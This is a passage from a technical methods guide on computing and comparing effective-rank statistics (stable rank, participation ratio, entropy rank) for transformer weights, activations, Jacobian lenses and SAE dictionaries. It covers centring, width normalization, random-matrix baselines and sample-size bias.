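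$$\text{stable rank} \le \text{participation ratio} \le \text{erank}(\lambda) \le \frac{(\sum\sigma)^2}{\sum\sigma^2} \le \text{erank}(\sigma) \le \text{rank}.$$

Here erank(λ) and erank(σ) are the entropy ranks on squares and on singular values. The 90% dimension has no fixed place in this order.

### What each formula responds to

The formulas can diverge further than the four-value example shows. Large weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones. The last column of the table is for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 900 of 0.1.

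| Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | One of 10, 900 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 1.19 |
| 90% dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy rank on squares | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| $(\sum\sigma)^2/\sum\sigma^2$ | 2.91 | 91.7 |
| Entropy rank on singular values | 3.36 | 631 |
| Numerical rank, small threshold | 4 | 901 |

The 900 weak directions hold only 8 percent of the sum of squares but 90 percent of the sum of singular values. They therefore barely affect the stable rank and the participation ratio, but largely determine the entropy rank on singular values. If these directions came from rounding or noise in a fitted lens, the entropy rank of 631 would mostly reflect noise.

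Del Giudice advises against dividing the sum by the largest eigenvalue, because the result ignores how the other eigenvalues are distributed. Ipsen and Saibaba are more favourable to the stable rank, because a small error in the matrix changes it only slightly. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on whether the smaller values are important to the analysis. The weakness of the 90% dimension is that its threshold is a convention. For the four-value matrix, raising the threshold to 95 percent gives a dimension of 3, and raising it to 99 percent gives 4.

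The choice of formula can also change which of two matrices has the higher effective rank. Every formula gives 2 for a matrix with singular values 3, 3, 0 and 0. A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a lower effective rank than that by stable rank or participation ratio, but a higher one by either entropy rank.

Something similar happens in trained models. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes with eight MLP widths each. They measured the covariance of the activations inside the MLPs and fitted power laws to the growth of effective rank with width. The exponents were between 0.87 and 1.07 for the entropy rank on eigenvalues and between 0.41 and 0.60 for the participation ratio. In the 130-million-parameter model, an eightfold widening would multiply the entropy rank by about 9 and the participation ratio by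 about 3.5. The model therefore uses all of its extra width as measured by the entropy rank, but less than half as measured by the participation ratio. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds weak directions, which fits the greater weight that the entropy rank gives to small eigenvalues. The participation-ratio exponents are rough because the fits explain only about a quarter of the variance at two of the three sizes.

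### Centring

Centring means subtracting the average vector from every vector before computing the spectrum. It can change an effective rank more than the choice of formula does.

Suppose a matrix has many rows, each a unit vector in 4,096 dimensions. Every row has the same component along one shared direction, which accounts for half its squared length. The other half is spread evenly over the remaining 4,095 directions and averages to zero across rows. As shares of the total, the eigenvalues are then 0.5 for the shared direction and 0.5/4,095 for each of the others, so the participation ratio is

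$$\frac{1}{0.5^2 + 4095\,(0.5/4095)^2} \approx 4.0 .$$

Centring subtracts the average row, which here is the shared component, and leaves 4,095 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 4,095. The stable rank rises from 2 to 4,095, and the entropy rank on squares from 128 to 4,095. The entropy rank on singular values is already about 3,901 before centring, so it changes little. If the shared component were added to half of the rows and subtracted from the other half, the average row would be zero and centring would change nothing.

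The uncentred spectrum is the right one for describing a weight matrix as a map from inputs to outputs, because the shared direction is part of that map. The centred spectrum is right for describing how a set of vectors, such as an SAE dictionary, differ from one another. Another reason to centre the unembedding $W_U$ is that subtracting the same vector from every token's row shifts all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. The same holds for a Jacobian lens's token vectors, but subtracting the average row from an MLP matrix would generally change what the model computes.

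Software may centre a matrix without the user noticing. Functions for covariance and principal component analysis normally subtract the mean, but a plain singular value decomposition does not. The old default loader in TransformerLens folded in the normalization gains and also centred $W_U$ over tokens. It centred the matrices that write to GPT-2's residual stream along the other axis, removing each output vector's average coordinate. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the weights as stored, and that version 4.0.0 removed the old one in September. A script that relied on the old default can therefore switch from a centred to an uncentred spectrum when it is rewritten for the current version.

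Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much this preprocessing changes the ranking of attention-head pairs in GPT-2 small. They ranked the pairs by composition score, which depends on the sizes of the singular values, and took the top 20 pairs of each of three types. Only 16 of these 60 pairs stayed in the top 20 for their type after preprocessing. When they ranked pairs by a measure that compares only the subspaces the heads use, 57 of the 60 stayed.

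Formulas can also differ in both centring and squaring. For activations, *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* computes the entropy rank from the singular values of the uncentred activation matrix, while Jha and Reagen use the eigenvalues of the centred covariance. On the unit vectors above, these methods give 3,901 and 4,095. The results are close only because the unsquared singular values already give the shared direction little weight.

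Del Giudice adds that authors should state whether their eigenvalues come from a covariance or a correlation matrix. Using a correlation matrix rescales every coordinate to the same variance, so two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.02 from the covariance matrix and 2 from the correlation matrix.

### Combining layers and heads

A paper that gives one effective rank for a whole model has combined the ranks of many matrices, and there are several ways to do that. If four layers have ranks of 10, 12, 14 and 300, their mean is 84 and their median is 13. Jha and Reagen plot medians over layers, while *The Order Is The Message* averages over the query, key and value matrices.

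Averaging the effective ranks of several layers gives a different result from pooling their eigenvalues and computing one rank. For example, if one layer has eigenvalues 1 and 1, and another has a single eigenvalue of 100, their participation ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Pooling all three eigenvalues gives 1.04, because the layer with the larger weights dominates. Rescaling each layer's eigenvalues to add up to 1 before pooling gives 2.67, which is higher than either layer's own value because the pooled list counts directions from both. For entropy ranks, the result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the exponential. Two layers with ranks of 10 and 1,000 have a mean rank of 505, but averaging their entropies and then taking the exponential gives 100.

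For attention weights, effective rank can be computed for each head or for the whole layer. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads has a 64-by-768 query matrix, so no effective rank for one head can exceed 64, while the layer's full query matrix can reach 768. The layer's value can't be calculated from the heads' values alone because, as with the fused query, key and value tensor, it also depends on how much the input directions of the parts overlap.

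Stacking heads into one matrix can even give a lower effective rank than one of the heads has alone. Suppose one head has 64 singular values of 1, another has a single nonzero singular value of 10, and the two read from orthogonal directions. Their stable ranks are 64 and 1, but the stable rank of the stacked matrix is 164/100 = 1.64. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that removing a row or column can raise the stable rank, which is impossible for ordinary rank. Real models can contain both kinds of head. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as a work in progress, finds heads with nearly flat spectra in the first layer of GPT-2 alongside heads with one or two dominant eigenvalues.

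That post analyses the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ for each head, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Apart from bias terms, this product determines GPT-2's attention scores. The factors are less meaningful on their own, because one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and compensate in $W_K$ without changing the scores. Doing so can give a factor almost any effective rank. In an example from Ipsen and Saibaba, scaled here to 64 dimensions, the factors are diagonal matrices. One has 63 diagonal entries of 1 and one of 10, and the other has 63 of 1 and one of 0.1. Their stable ranks are 1.63 and 63.01, and their product is the identity, which has a stable rank of 64.

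The product therefore better describes what a head does, while the factors are better for studying the stored weights, for instance to compress them. Pythia and Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before comparing them, so $W_Q^\top W_K$ gives the scores only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

Some papers also divide the effective rank by the head dimension or the matrix width, which puts it on a different scale.

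### Inferring an unstated formula

If a paper reports an effective rank for a particular layer without giving the formula, one can compute every candidate on that layer and see which matches to the printed precision. This works best on a layer with unequal singular values, because all the formulas agree when the singular values are equal. Six formulas, each computed with and without centring and on one head, a whole layer or a fused tensor, give 36 candidates, so one may match by chance. A second printed value is needed to confirm the match.

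Mathematical bounds can eliminate some candidates without loading the file:

- An effective rank cannot exceed the matrix's shorter side. One way to get an impossible value is to mix logarithm bases. The unsquared entropy of the four-value example is 1.75 bits, and 2 to the power of 1.75 is 3.36, but *e* to the power of 1.75 is 5.75, more than the four directions available.
- A value below 1 cannot be an effective rank of a nonzero matrix. It may be an entropy before exponentiation, or a rank divided by the width.
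- No entropy rank or participation ratio can be lower than the stable rank of the same matrix. *ER-LoRA* (2025) states this for the entropy rank, under one setting of its formula. If a paper's numbers violate it, they come from different matrices or have the wrong labels.
- The participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, because the sum of the squared shares is at least the square of the largest share. If a layer has a stable rank of 20 and an "effective rank" of 500, the latter is not a participation ratio.

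The order of the formulas also holds for means over layers, but the last bound does not. Stable ranks of 1 and 39 have a mean of 20, whose square is 400, but the mean participation ratio could be as high as 761.

Related numbers in the same paper can provide another check. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* reports an average entropy gap of 0.38 between weights trained with Muon and with AdamW, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.46 between entropy ranks. For the attention input projection, it reports effective ranks of 58.0 and 386.0, a ratio of 6.7. If these effective ranks are exponentials of the same entropy, the entropy gap for that matrix must be 1.90, five times the average. The matrix may be exceptional, the effective ranks may use another formula, or they may describe the fused tensor while the entropies describe its parts. Someone reproducing the values should check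 all three possibilities.

The way a statistic scales can show whether it was computed from singular values or their squares. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its singular values and quadruples their squares. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* defines λ as the squared singular value, so the sum of the λ should grow with the square of the entries' standard deviation. But the post reports that the sum grows linearly with the standard deviation, and it equates the sum of λ² with the squared Frobenius norm. Both statements are true if λ is the unsquared singular value. If the post's participation ratios also use unsquared values, they follow the formula in *The Order Is The Message*, and a reproduction that uses the stated definition will get lower numbers.

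## Normalizing by hidden width and comparing with random matrices

Comparing a statistic across models of different widths can mislead, even with the right tensor and formula. Most weight statistics depend on the size of the matrix, including when its entries are random. A stable rank of 190 is about what a random matrix would have at width 768, but it would be very low at width 4,096. Random matrices are therefore a useful reference, and the expected values of their statistics are easy to calculate.

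### A square matrix of random numbers

Take an *n*-by-*n* matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Each squared entry averages *s*², so the squared Frobenius norm is about *n*²*s*². The spectral norm is the largest value of $u^\top W v$ over all unit vectors *u* and *v*. A standard inequality shows that the free choice of *u* adds at most *s*√*n* on average, and the free choice of *v* adds at most another *s*√*n*. For large *n* the matrix comes very close to this limit, so

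$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \approx 2s\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{stable rank} \approx \frac{n^2s^2}{4s^2n} = \frac{n}{4}.$$

The participation ratio also needs the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the squared dot products over all pairs of columns. Each column's dot product with itself is about *ns*², so these *n* terms contribute *n*³*s*⁴. There are about *n*² pairs of different columns, whose squared dot products average *ns*⁴, so they contribute another *n*³*s*⁴. The participation ratio is therefore

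$$\frac{(n^2s^2)^2}{2n^3s^4} = \frac{n}{2}.$$

At width 768 this gives a stable rank of 192 and a participation ratio of 384. At width 4,096 it gives 1,024 and 2,048. A single random draw at either width is usually within a percent or two of these values.

The entry size *s* cancels out of both ranks but not the norms. With *s* = 0.02, the spectral norm is 1.11 at width 768 and 2.56 at width 4,096. Many networks instead start training with smaller entries in wider layers. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) considers entries with variance *g*/*n*, which give a square matrix a spectral norm of 2√*g* at every width. Two models' spectral norms may therefore differ because their developers initialized them differently.

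These values also assume that the entries average zero. A mean of a tenth of the standard deviation would be hard to see in a histogram, but it would add a single direction with a singular value of 0.1*sn*, which grows faster with width than 2*s*√*n*. The stable rank would then fall from 192 to about 79 at width 768, and from 1,024 to about 96 at width 4,096.

### Rectangular matrices and the Marchenko-Pastur law

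Most matrices in a transformer are not square. For these, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the whole spectrum of a random matrix. As *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) states it, let *M* be the longer side of the matrix, *N* the shorter side and γ = *N*/*M*. As the matrix grows, the distribution of the rescaled eigenvalues $x = \sigma_i^2/(Ms^2)$ approaches a fixed curve that depends only on γ:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}}{2\pi\gamma x}, \qquad x_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma})^2 .$$

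No eigenvalues lie outside the two edges $x_-$ and $x_+$, apart from small fluctuations. For a square matrix the edges are 0 and 4. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide they are 0.25 and 2.25, so its singular values are more nearly equal. The curve has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + γ, which gives

$$\text{stable rank} \approx \frac{N}{(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} \approx \frac{N}{1+\gamma}.$$

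The table applies these formulas to random matrices with the shapes found in GPT-2 small.

| Matrix | Shape | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank / 768 | Stable rank / shorter side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 192 | 384 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One head's queries | 64 × 768 | 38.5 | 59 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| MLP input | 768 × 3,072 | 341 | 614 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | 608 | 756 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

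Shape alone could make the stable rank of GPT-2's MLP matrices 1.8 times that of its attention output matrices. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) deals with a related bias in fitted power-law exponents.

*SETOL* (2025) explains that the law describes a layer before training. Training then changes the spectrum. Several methods treat the trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) fits the curve to the trained spectrum and counts the singular values inside the curve's edges as noise. The paper on pruning uses a similar decomposition as a modelling device, without claiming that trained weights have this form.

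Using the upper edge as a threshold also requires an estimate of *s*, which can be wrong. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + *M*/*N*. In a random square matrix, the median squared singular value is about 0.65 times the mean, so the true upper edge is 6.1 times the median. With this estimate, the usual edge formula would put the threshold at twice the median, and about 31 percent of the singular values of a random square matrix would count as learned outliers. The paper warns that its threshold is approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian. Running such a method on a random matrix of the same shape shows how many false outliers it produces.

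### The same share or the same number

The random matrices have stable ranks of 192 and 1,024. Dividing each by its width gives 0.25 for both, because the difference came only from size.

Suppose that two trained models, also with widths of 768 and 4,096, both have a participation ratio of 40. Dividing by width gives 0.052 and 0.0098, which creates a fivefold difference between models that use the same number of directions.

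Dividing by width helps test whether models use a constant share of the directions available to them, as random matrices do. The raw number is better for testing whether the task or the text fixes how many directions a model needs, whatever its width. If the statistic grows with width, but less than proportionally, the two versions can support opposite conclusions. For example, a statistic that grows with the square root of width is 2.3 times as large at width 4,096 as at width 768, but after division it is only 0.43 times as large. A paper that prints the raw value and the width lets readers test either hypothesis.

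Activations in real models sometimes behave like the second example. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured participation ratios in eight base models. On one set of prompts, the ratios ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 in the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next prediction, and they did not grow systematically with width. A model with *d* = 4,096 and a much larger one with *d* = 2,880 had similarly low values. If both values were 4, dividing by *d* would make the first model look 30 percent less complex than the second. The choice of prompts had a larger effect than width, since another set raised the typical value from about 4 to about 14.

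### Which dimension to divide by

Some papers that report a "normalized" rank divide by something other than the hidden width. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) divides by the shorter side of each matrix, which is the highest rank the matrix can have. This makes sense for compression, the paper's subject, because the result is the fraction of a matrix's directions kept after truncating it to its effective rank. The paper also weights each matrix by its shorter side when averaging over the model, so large matrices count for more.

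The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the key matrix is 1,024 by 4,096. Random matrices with these shapes have stable ranks of 1,024 and 455. Dividing by the hidden width gives 0.25 and 0.11, so the key matrix seems to use less than half as much of the space as the query matrix. Dividing by the shorter side instead gives 0.25 and 0.44, so the key matrix seems to use nearly twice as much. Dividing each stable rank by the value for a random matrix of the same shape gives 1 for both.

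The head dimension is usually the best denominator for the effective rank of a single attention head. A head in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, so its effective rank divided by width cannot exceed 64/768 = 0.083. The limit for a head in Llama 3.1 8B is 128/4,096 = 0.031. Comparing these ratios between the two models would mostly reflect the difference in their limits.

A stable rank below the head dimension does not by itself show that training compressed the head. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) compares the geometric mean of the query and key stable ranks with the head dimension and interprets the shortfall as severe compression. But a random 64-by-768 matrix has a stable rank of 38.5, or 60 percent of the head dimension, so only values well below that suggest an effect of training. The comparison also depends on whether the matrices belong to one head or to the whole layer, because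 a random 768-by-768 query matrix has a stable rank three times GPT-2's head dimension.

Dividing the participation ratio by the number of vectors understates how evenly large dictionaries cover the space. A random dictionary of 16,384 vectors at *d* = 4,096 has a participation ratio of about 3,277, and one with 65,536 vectors has about 3,855. Dividing these by the number of vectors gives 0.20 and 0.06, even though the larger dictionary covers the space more evenly. Dividing by *d* instead gives 0.80 and 0.94.

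When there are fewer vectors than the width, the number of vectors limits how large the ratio can be. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that about 96 directions account for 95 percent of the variance in a covariance matrix of gradients from Mistral-7B, a ratio of 0.023 with *d* = 4,096. But the estimate used only 200 pieces of text. If each text supplied a single gradient, the ratio could not have exceeded 200/4,096 = 0.049 for any model of that width. The paper keeps the ratio as a description of its sample and warns against treating it as a property of the model.

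Even subtracting 1 can cause a mismatch. Jha and Reagen divide effective ranks by the MLP width *D* in one place and by *D* − 1 in another, and define a third version as (rank − 1)/(*D* − 1), which ranges from exactly 0 to 1. For a participation ratio of 14 and *D* = 768, the first two give about 0.018 and the third gives 0.017. The relative difference is about 7 percent and grows as the rank approaches 1.

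### Norms and cosines

A vector with *d* coordinates of typical size *s* has a length of about *s*√*d*. With *s* = 1, that is 27.7 at width 768 and 64 at width 4,096. Dividing the length by √*d* gives the root-mean-square coordinate, which is comparable across widths. For an *m*-by-*n* matrix, the corresponding divisor is √(*mn*) for the Frobenius norm and √*m* + √*n* for the spectral norm. Both quotients are about *s* for a random matrix whose entries have typical size *s*.

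Cosine similarities between random vectors shrink as width increases. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the cosine has a mean square of 1/*d*. Its mean is zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.016 at width 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations from zero in the narrower model and 6.4 in the wider one.

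A search over many vectors needs a higher threshold. Among 50,000 random directions, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the best match for a given vector typically has a cosine of 0.15 at width 768 and 0.07 at width 4,096. A nearest-token cosine of 0.15 is therefore no better than chance in GPT-2 small, but it would be a strong result in a model with *d* = 4,096.

These figures assume that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, which is rarely true of vectors inside a model. For a set of unit vectors, the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector with itself, is exactly one divided by their uncentred participation ratio. If that ratio is 40, the typical cosine is 0.16 at any width, several times the value for random directions. Multiplying by √*d* to adjust for width would give 4.4 at width 768 and 10.1 at width 4,096, again making two sets of vectors with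 the same spread look different.

### Measured growth with width

Jha and Reagen varied the MLP width *D* while holding most other things fixed. They trained models of about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, with the hidden width *d* fixed at 512 or 768 and *D* between *d* and 8*d*. They measured activations, so their results do not show how the spectra of weight matrices change with the hidden width.

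In the 130-million-parameter models, the effect of widening the MLP looks different after dividing by *D*. As *D* rose from 768 to 6,144, the median participation ratio over layers rose from 14 to 53 and the entropy rank from 135 to 1,257. After division by *D*, the participation ratio fell from 0.018 to 0.009, while the entropy rank rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20. A paper could therefore accurately report that widening the MLP nearly quadrupled the number of dominant directions, or that it halved that number as a fraction of *D*.

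The participation ratio also grew irregularly with width. In the 250-million-parameter models, it was 20 at *D* = *d*, 65 at 2*d* and 23 at 6*d*. Comparing only the first two widths would suggest that the ratio grows faster than width, but comparing only the first and third would suggest that it barely grows.

Because of this scatter, the fitted exponents are uncertain. An exponent of 0 means that the participation ratio does not depend on width, and 1 means that it grows in proportion to width. For their standard models, Jha and Reagen estimated exponents of 0.45 ± 0.78, 0.60 ± 0.41 and 0.41 ± 0.67. All three confidence intervals include 1, and two also include 0. The claim that the participation ratio grows more slowly than width has better support from models that normalize activations after each block, where the exponents were 0.56 ± 0.36 and 0.52 ± 0.29 and both intervals exclude 1.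 For the entropy rank, every interval in the standard models includes 1 and excludes 0, so dividing by *D* is reasonable there. None of the models had more than 250 million parameters, so applying these exponents to a 7-billion-parameter model would be a large extrapolation.

### Random directions and rotated vectors

One can also normalize a measurement by comparing it with the same measurement on random vectors in the same model, instead of dividing by a dimension. Gurnee and colleagues do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to test whether MLPs amplify J-lens token vectors more than other directions. They feed a unit vector at layer ℓ into the next layer's MLP, measure the length of the output, and divide by the median length for random directions. They call this ratio the MLP gain, and its median for random directions is 1 by construction.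 For each type of vector, they took the median over 2,000 directions.

The J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 in roughly the first third of the model. Their gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers, which the paper calls the workspace, and fell again near the output. The gain for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. Gurnee and colleagues describe the gain as a first approximation, because in normal use an MLP receives many directions at once and may respond differently to the combination.

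Dividing by the random value removes the overall scale of the weights, but it doesn't remove every effect of width. For a linear map, a random unit vector comes out with a typical length of $\lVert W\rVert_F/\sqrt{d}$, and no unit vector can come out longer than the largest singular value. The largest possible gain is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_2}{\lVert W\rVert_F/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{\text{stable rank}}} .$$

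A square random matrix can reach a gain of only 2. A gain of 10 requires a stable rank of at most *d*/100, or 41 at width 4,096. If a map has 41 equally strong directions and sends the rest to zero, a vector in their span has a gain of 10 at width 4,096 but only 4.3 at width 768. MLPs are not linear, so this calculation is only a guide, but a gain of 4 measured on a smaller open model does not necessarily contradict the paper.

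The MLP's nonlinearity also makes its measured gain depend on the length of the input. Many open models use gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together, so for small inputs, doubling the input makes the output about four times as long. A normalization step usually precedes the MLP and would rescale a unit vector to length √*d*, so including or omitting it can change the gain. Anyone repeating the measurement should state whether they included it.

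Random directions are also a fairly weak comparison for a J-lens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, argue that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow as they pass through the network. If so, some amplification by the next MLP follows from how the lens works. Gurnee and colleagues also measured SAE dictionary vectors, which come from a method that doesn't use the lens's derivatives, and found the highest gains among those most closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors. In the early workspace layers, the top 1 percent had higher gains than the J-lens vectors. This makes it less likely that the gain is only an artefact of the lens, although the lens still determined which SAE vectors counted as aligned.

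J-lens vectors differ from random directions both in where they point within the model and in how they cluster relative to one another. To separate these two properties, Gurnee and colleagues applied one random rotation to the whole set. This preserves the vectors' lengths, the cosines between them and their spectrum, but breaks their alignment with the model's weights. They used this control to look for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. A head scored highly if it amplified the vectors more than random directions and if each vector's output resembled that vector more than the others in the set. The best heads for the original vectors scored well above the best heads for the rotated ones, so clustering alone cannot explain the result.

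Rotation doesn't change effective rank, so a rotated control is useless for that statistic. Random vectors with the same covariance are a third option. Gurnee and colleagues compared a dictionary of a million SAE vectors with such a set when measuring how sharply each vector singles out a few tokens. This control keeps the dictionary's high-variance directions but removes the arrangement of individual vectors.

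### Removing the identity from a Jacobian lens

For a J-lens, subtracting the identity part is often the most important correction. In the earlier-described comparison by jeeva2812 of trained and randomly initialized Olmo 3 lenses on 32 random directions, subtracting it lowered the cosine similarity from 0.509 to 0.008.

The high raw similarity doesn't require any agreement between the two networks. For a unit vector *v*, write the trained lens's output as *v* + *a* and the random one's as *v* + *b*. If *a* and *b* are at right angles to each other and to *v*, the cosine is

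$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert a\rVert^2)(1+\lVert b\rVert^2)}} .$$

The cosine depends only on the lengths of the added parts. If both had length 0.98, for instance, it would be 0.51. The remaining 0.008 is about half the typical cosine of two random directions at *d* = 4,096. An average over 32 evenly spread random cosines would vary by only about 0.003, so there may still be a faint similarity, though a tiny one compared with 0.509.

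In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, jeeva2812 reports that the lenses' steady movement in one direction during training was visible only after the subtraction, and that raw cosines badly understate how much the lenses changed. The noise threshold must change too. jeeva2812 does not say whether the cosine of 0.987 between two fits to the same checkpoint was measured before or after subtraction. If it was the raw value and the added part was as long as *v*, the same amount of noise would give 0.974 after subtraction.

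The identity part distorts effective ranks, and dividing by width cannot correct this. Suppose the layers add only one direction, so that a lens has one singular value of 10 and all the others equal to 1. Its participation ratio is 70 at width 768 and 1,248 at width 4,096. Dividing by width gives 0.09 and 0.30, which still differ. Subtracting the identity first gives a participation ratio of 1 at both widths.

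The amount of the identity to subtract depends on how the code normalizes the lens. In a *JLence* matrix fitted to 128-token prompts, the identity part has a weight of only 1/64.5, so subtracting the full identity would leave a matrix close to minus the identity. Any two such matrices would have a cosine similarity near 1, so the correction would create the false agreement it was meant to remove.

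### SAEs trained on random transformers

Comparing with random weights can also show whether a measure responds to training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. In one copy, they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the original matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the embedding and unembedding matrices. The third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

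For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 dictionary vectors, based on the text that activated them. It then tried to use each explanation to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, the scores for trained and randomized transformers were similar, while the noise control scored near chance. The scores for trained and randomized models differed somewhat in Pythia-70m, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar.

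The copies with matched means and variances resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained original did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and the matched copies keep the trained size. A random baseline should therefore use the trained matrix's *s*, or part of any difference will reflect the scale of the weights.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely each dictionary vector's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests that the SAEs found more abstract features there. In the randomized models, it stayed low, and many vectors responded to only one or a few tokens. They claim only that high average scores do not show that SAEs have found learned computations, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained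 transformers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes the SAE's dictionary at random vectors and trains only the rest. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the model's predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. On a test of how well five dictionary vectors together could identify a concept, SAEs with frozen random parts scored 3 to 8 percent lower than fully trained ones. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random dictionary matched and sometimes beat standard trained SAEs. If the frozen vectors point evenly in all directions, their cosines and effective ranks are the random values given above. An SAE can therefore score well on these tests with a dictionary whose weight statistics look random.

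## How sample size changes the result

Many published statistics are computed from a subsample of the available vectors, such as 2,000 of the 50,000 token vectors in a Jacobian lens. Different random subsamples give different values, and this scatter is the sampling error. The average over all possible subsamples can also differ from the value for the full set. This difference is the bias, and repeating the draw doesn't reduce it.

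A median over many vectors has little bias, so sampling error is the main concern. The J-space MLP gain, for example, is a median over 2,000 directions. In a sorted random sample of 2,000 values, the population median lies between the 956th and 1,044th values about 95 percent of the time. An effective rank also has sampling error, but its bias can be thousands of times larger than that error.

### Why effective rank grows with the number of vectors

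Take *N* unit vectors as the rows of a matrix. The sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the squared lengths, which is *N*. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of vectors. *N* of these pairs match a vector with itself and contribute 1 each. The other *N*(*N* − 1) pairs have some mean squared cosine *c*. The uncentred participation ratio is therefore

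$$\frac{N^2}{N + N(N-1)c} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)c}.$$

Random subsampling doesn't change the expected value of *c*, but self-pairs make up a larger fraction of the pairs in a small sample, which lowers the ratio. For isotropic vectors, which point evenly in all directions, *c* is 1/*d*. The table shows the effect of sample size at *d* = 4,096. Its last two columns use the Marchenko-Pastur law.

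| Number of vectors | Participation ratio | Stable rank | 90% dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,344 | 693 | about 1,340 |
| 10,000 | 2,906 | 1,523 | about 2,860 |
| 50,000 | 3,786 | 2,476 | about 3,430 |
| No limit | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,687 |

Repeating the measurement with different random seeds does not reveal the bias. Across random draws of 2,000 isotropic vectors, the participation ratio has a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so ten seeds would give nearly the same number every time, even though that number is a third of the population value.

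The bias is small when the effective rank is far below *N*. If the population effective rank is 20 in one layer and 2,000 in another, samples of 2,000 vectors give about 19.8 and 1,000. The ratio between the layers falls from 100 to about 50, so a small sample flattens a plot of effective rank by layer.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

Neuroscientists have long had to deal with this bias because they can record only some neurons and show only some stimuli. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) reports that estimates from a finite number of trials tend to be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for a matrix of *P* stimuli by *Q* neurons:

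$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}} .$$

The rule assumes that rows and columns are centred and of uniform length, and that all three quantities are large. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true ratio of 50, it predicts a measured ratio of 28.6. A token vector from a released lens has all *d* coordinates, so the 1/*Q* term drops out and the number of vectors is the only sample size that matters.

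The correction is to leave out the self-pairs. One averages the squared cosine over distinct pairs only, which gives *c*, and reports 1/*c*. If a paper gives only the participation ratio and *N*, one can recover *c* by rearranging the first formula:

$$c = \frac{1/\text{PR} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

The correction raises a ratio of 1,344 from 2,000 vectors to 4,096, but it raises a ratio of 20 from the same number of vectors only to 20.2.

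Removing the bias increases the scatter. With 2,000 isotropic vectors, the corrected value has a standard deviation of about 4, compared with 0.4 for the uncorrected value. With only 10 vectors, the scatter is about 20 percent. The corrected value can slightly exceed *d* even when the code is correct. Chun and colleagues point out that a small bias remains, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

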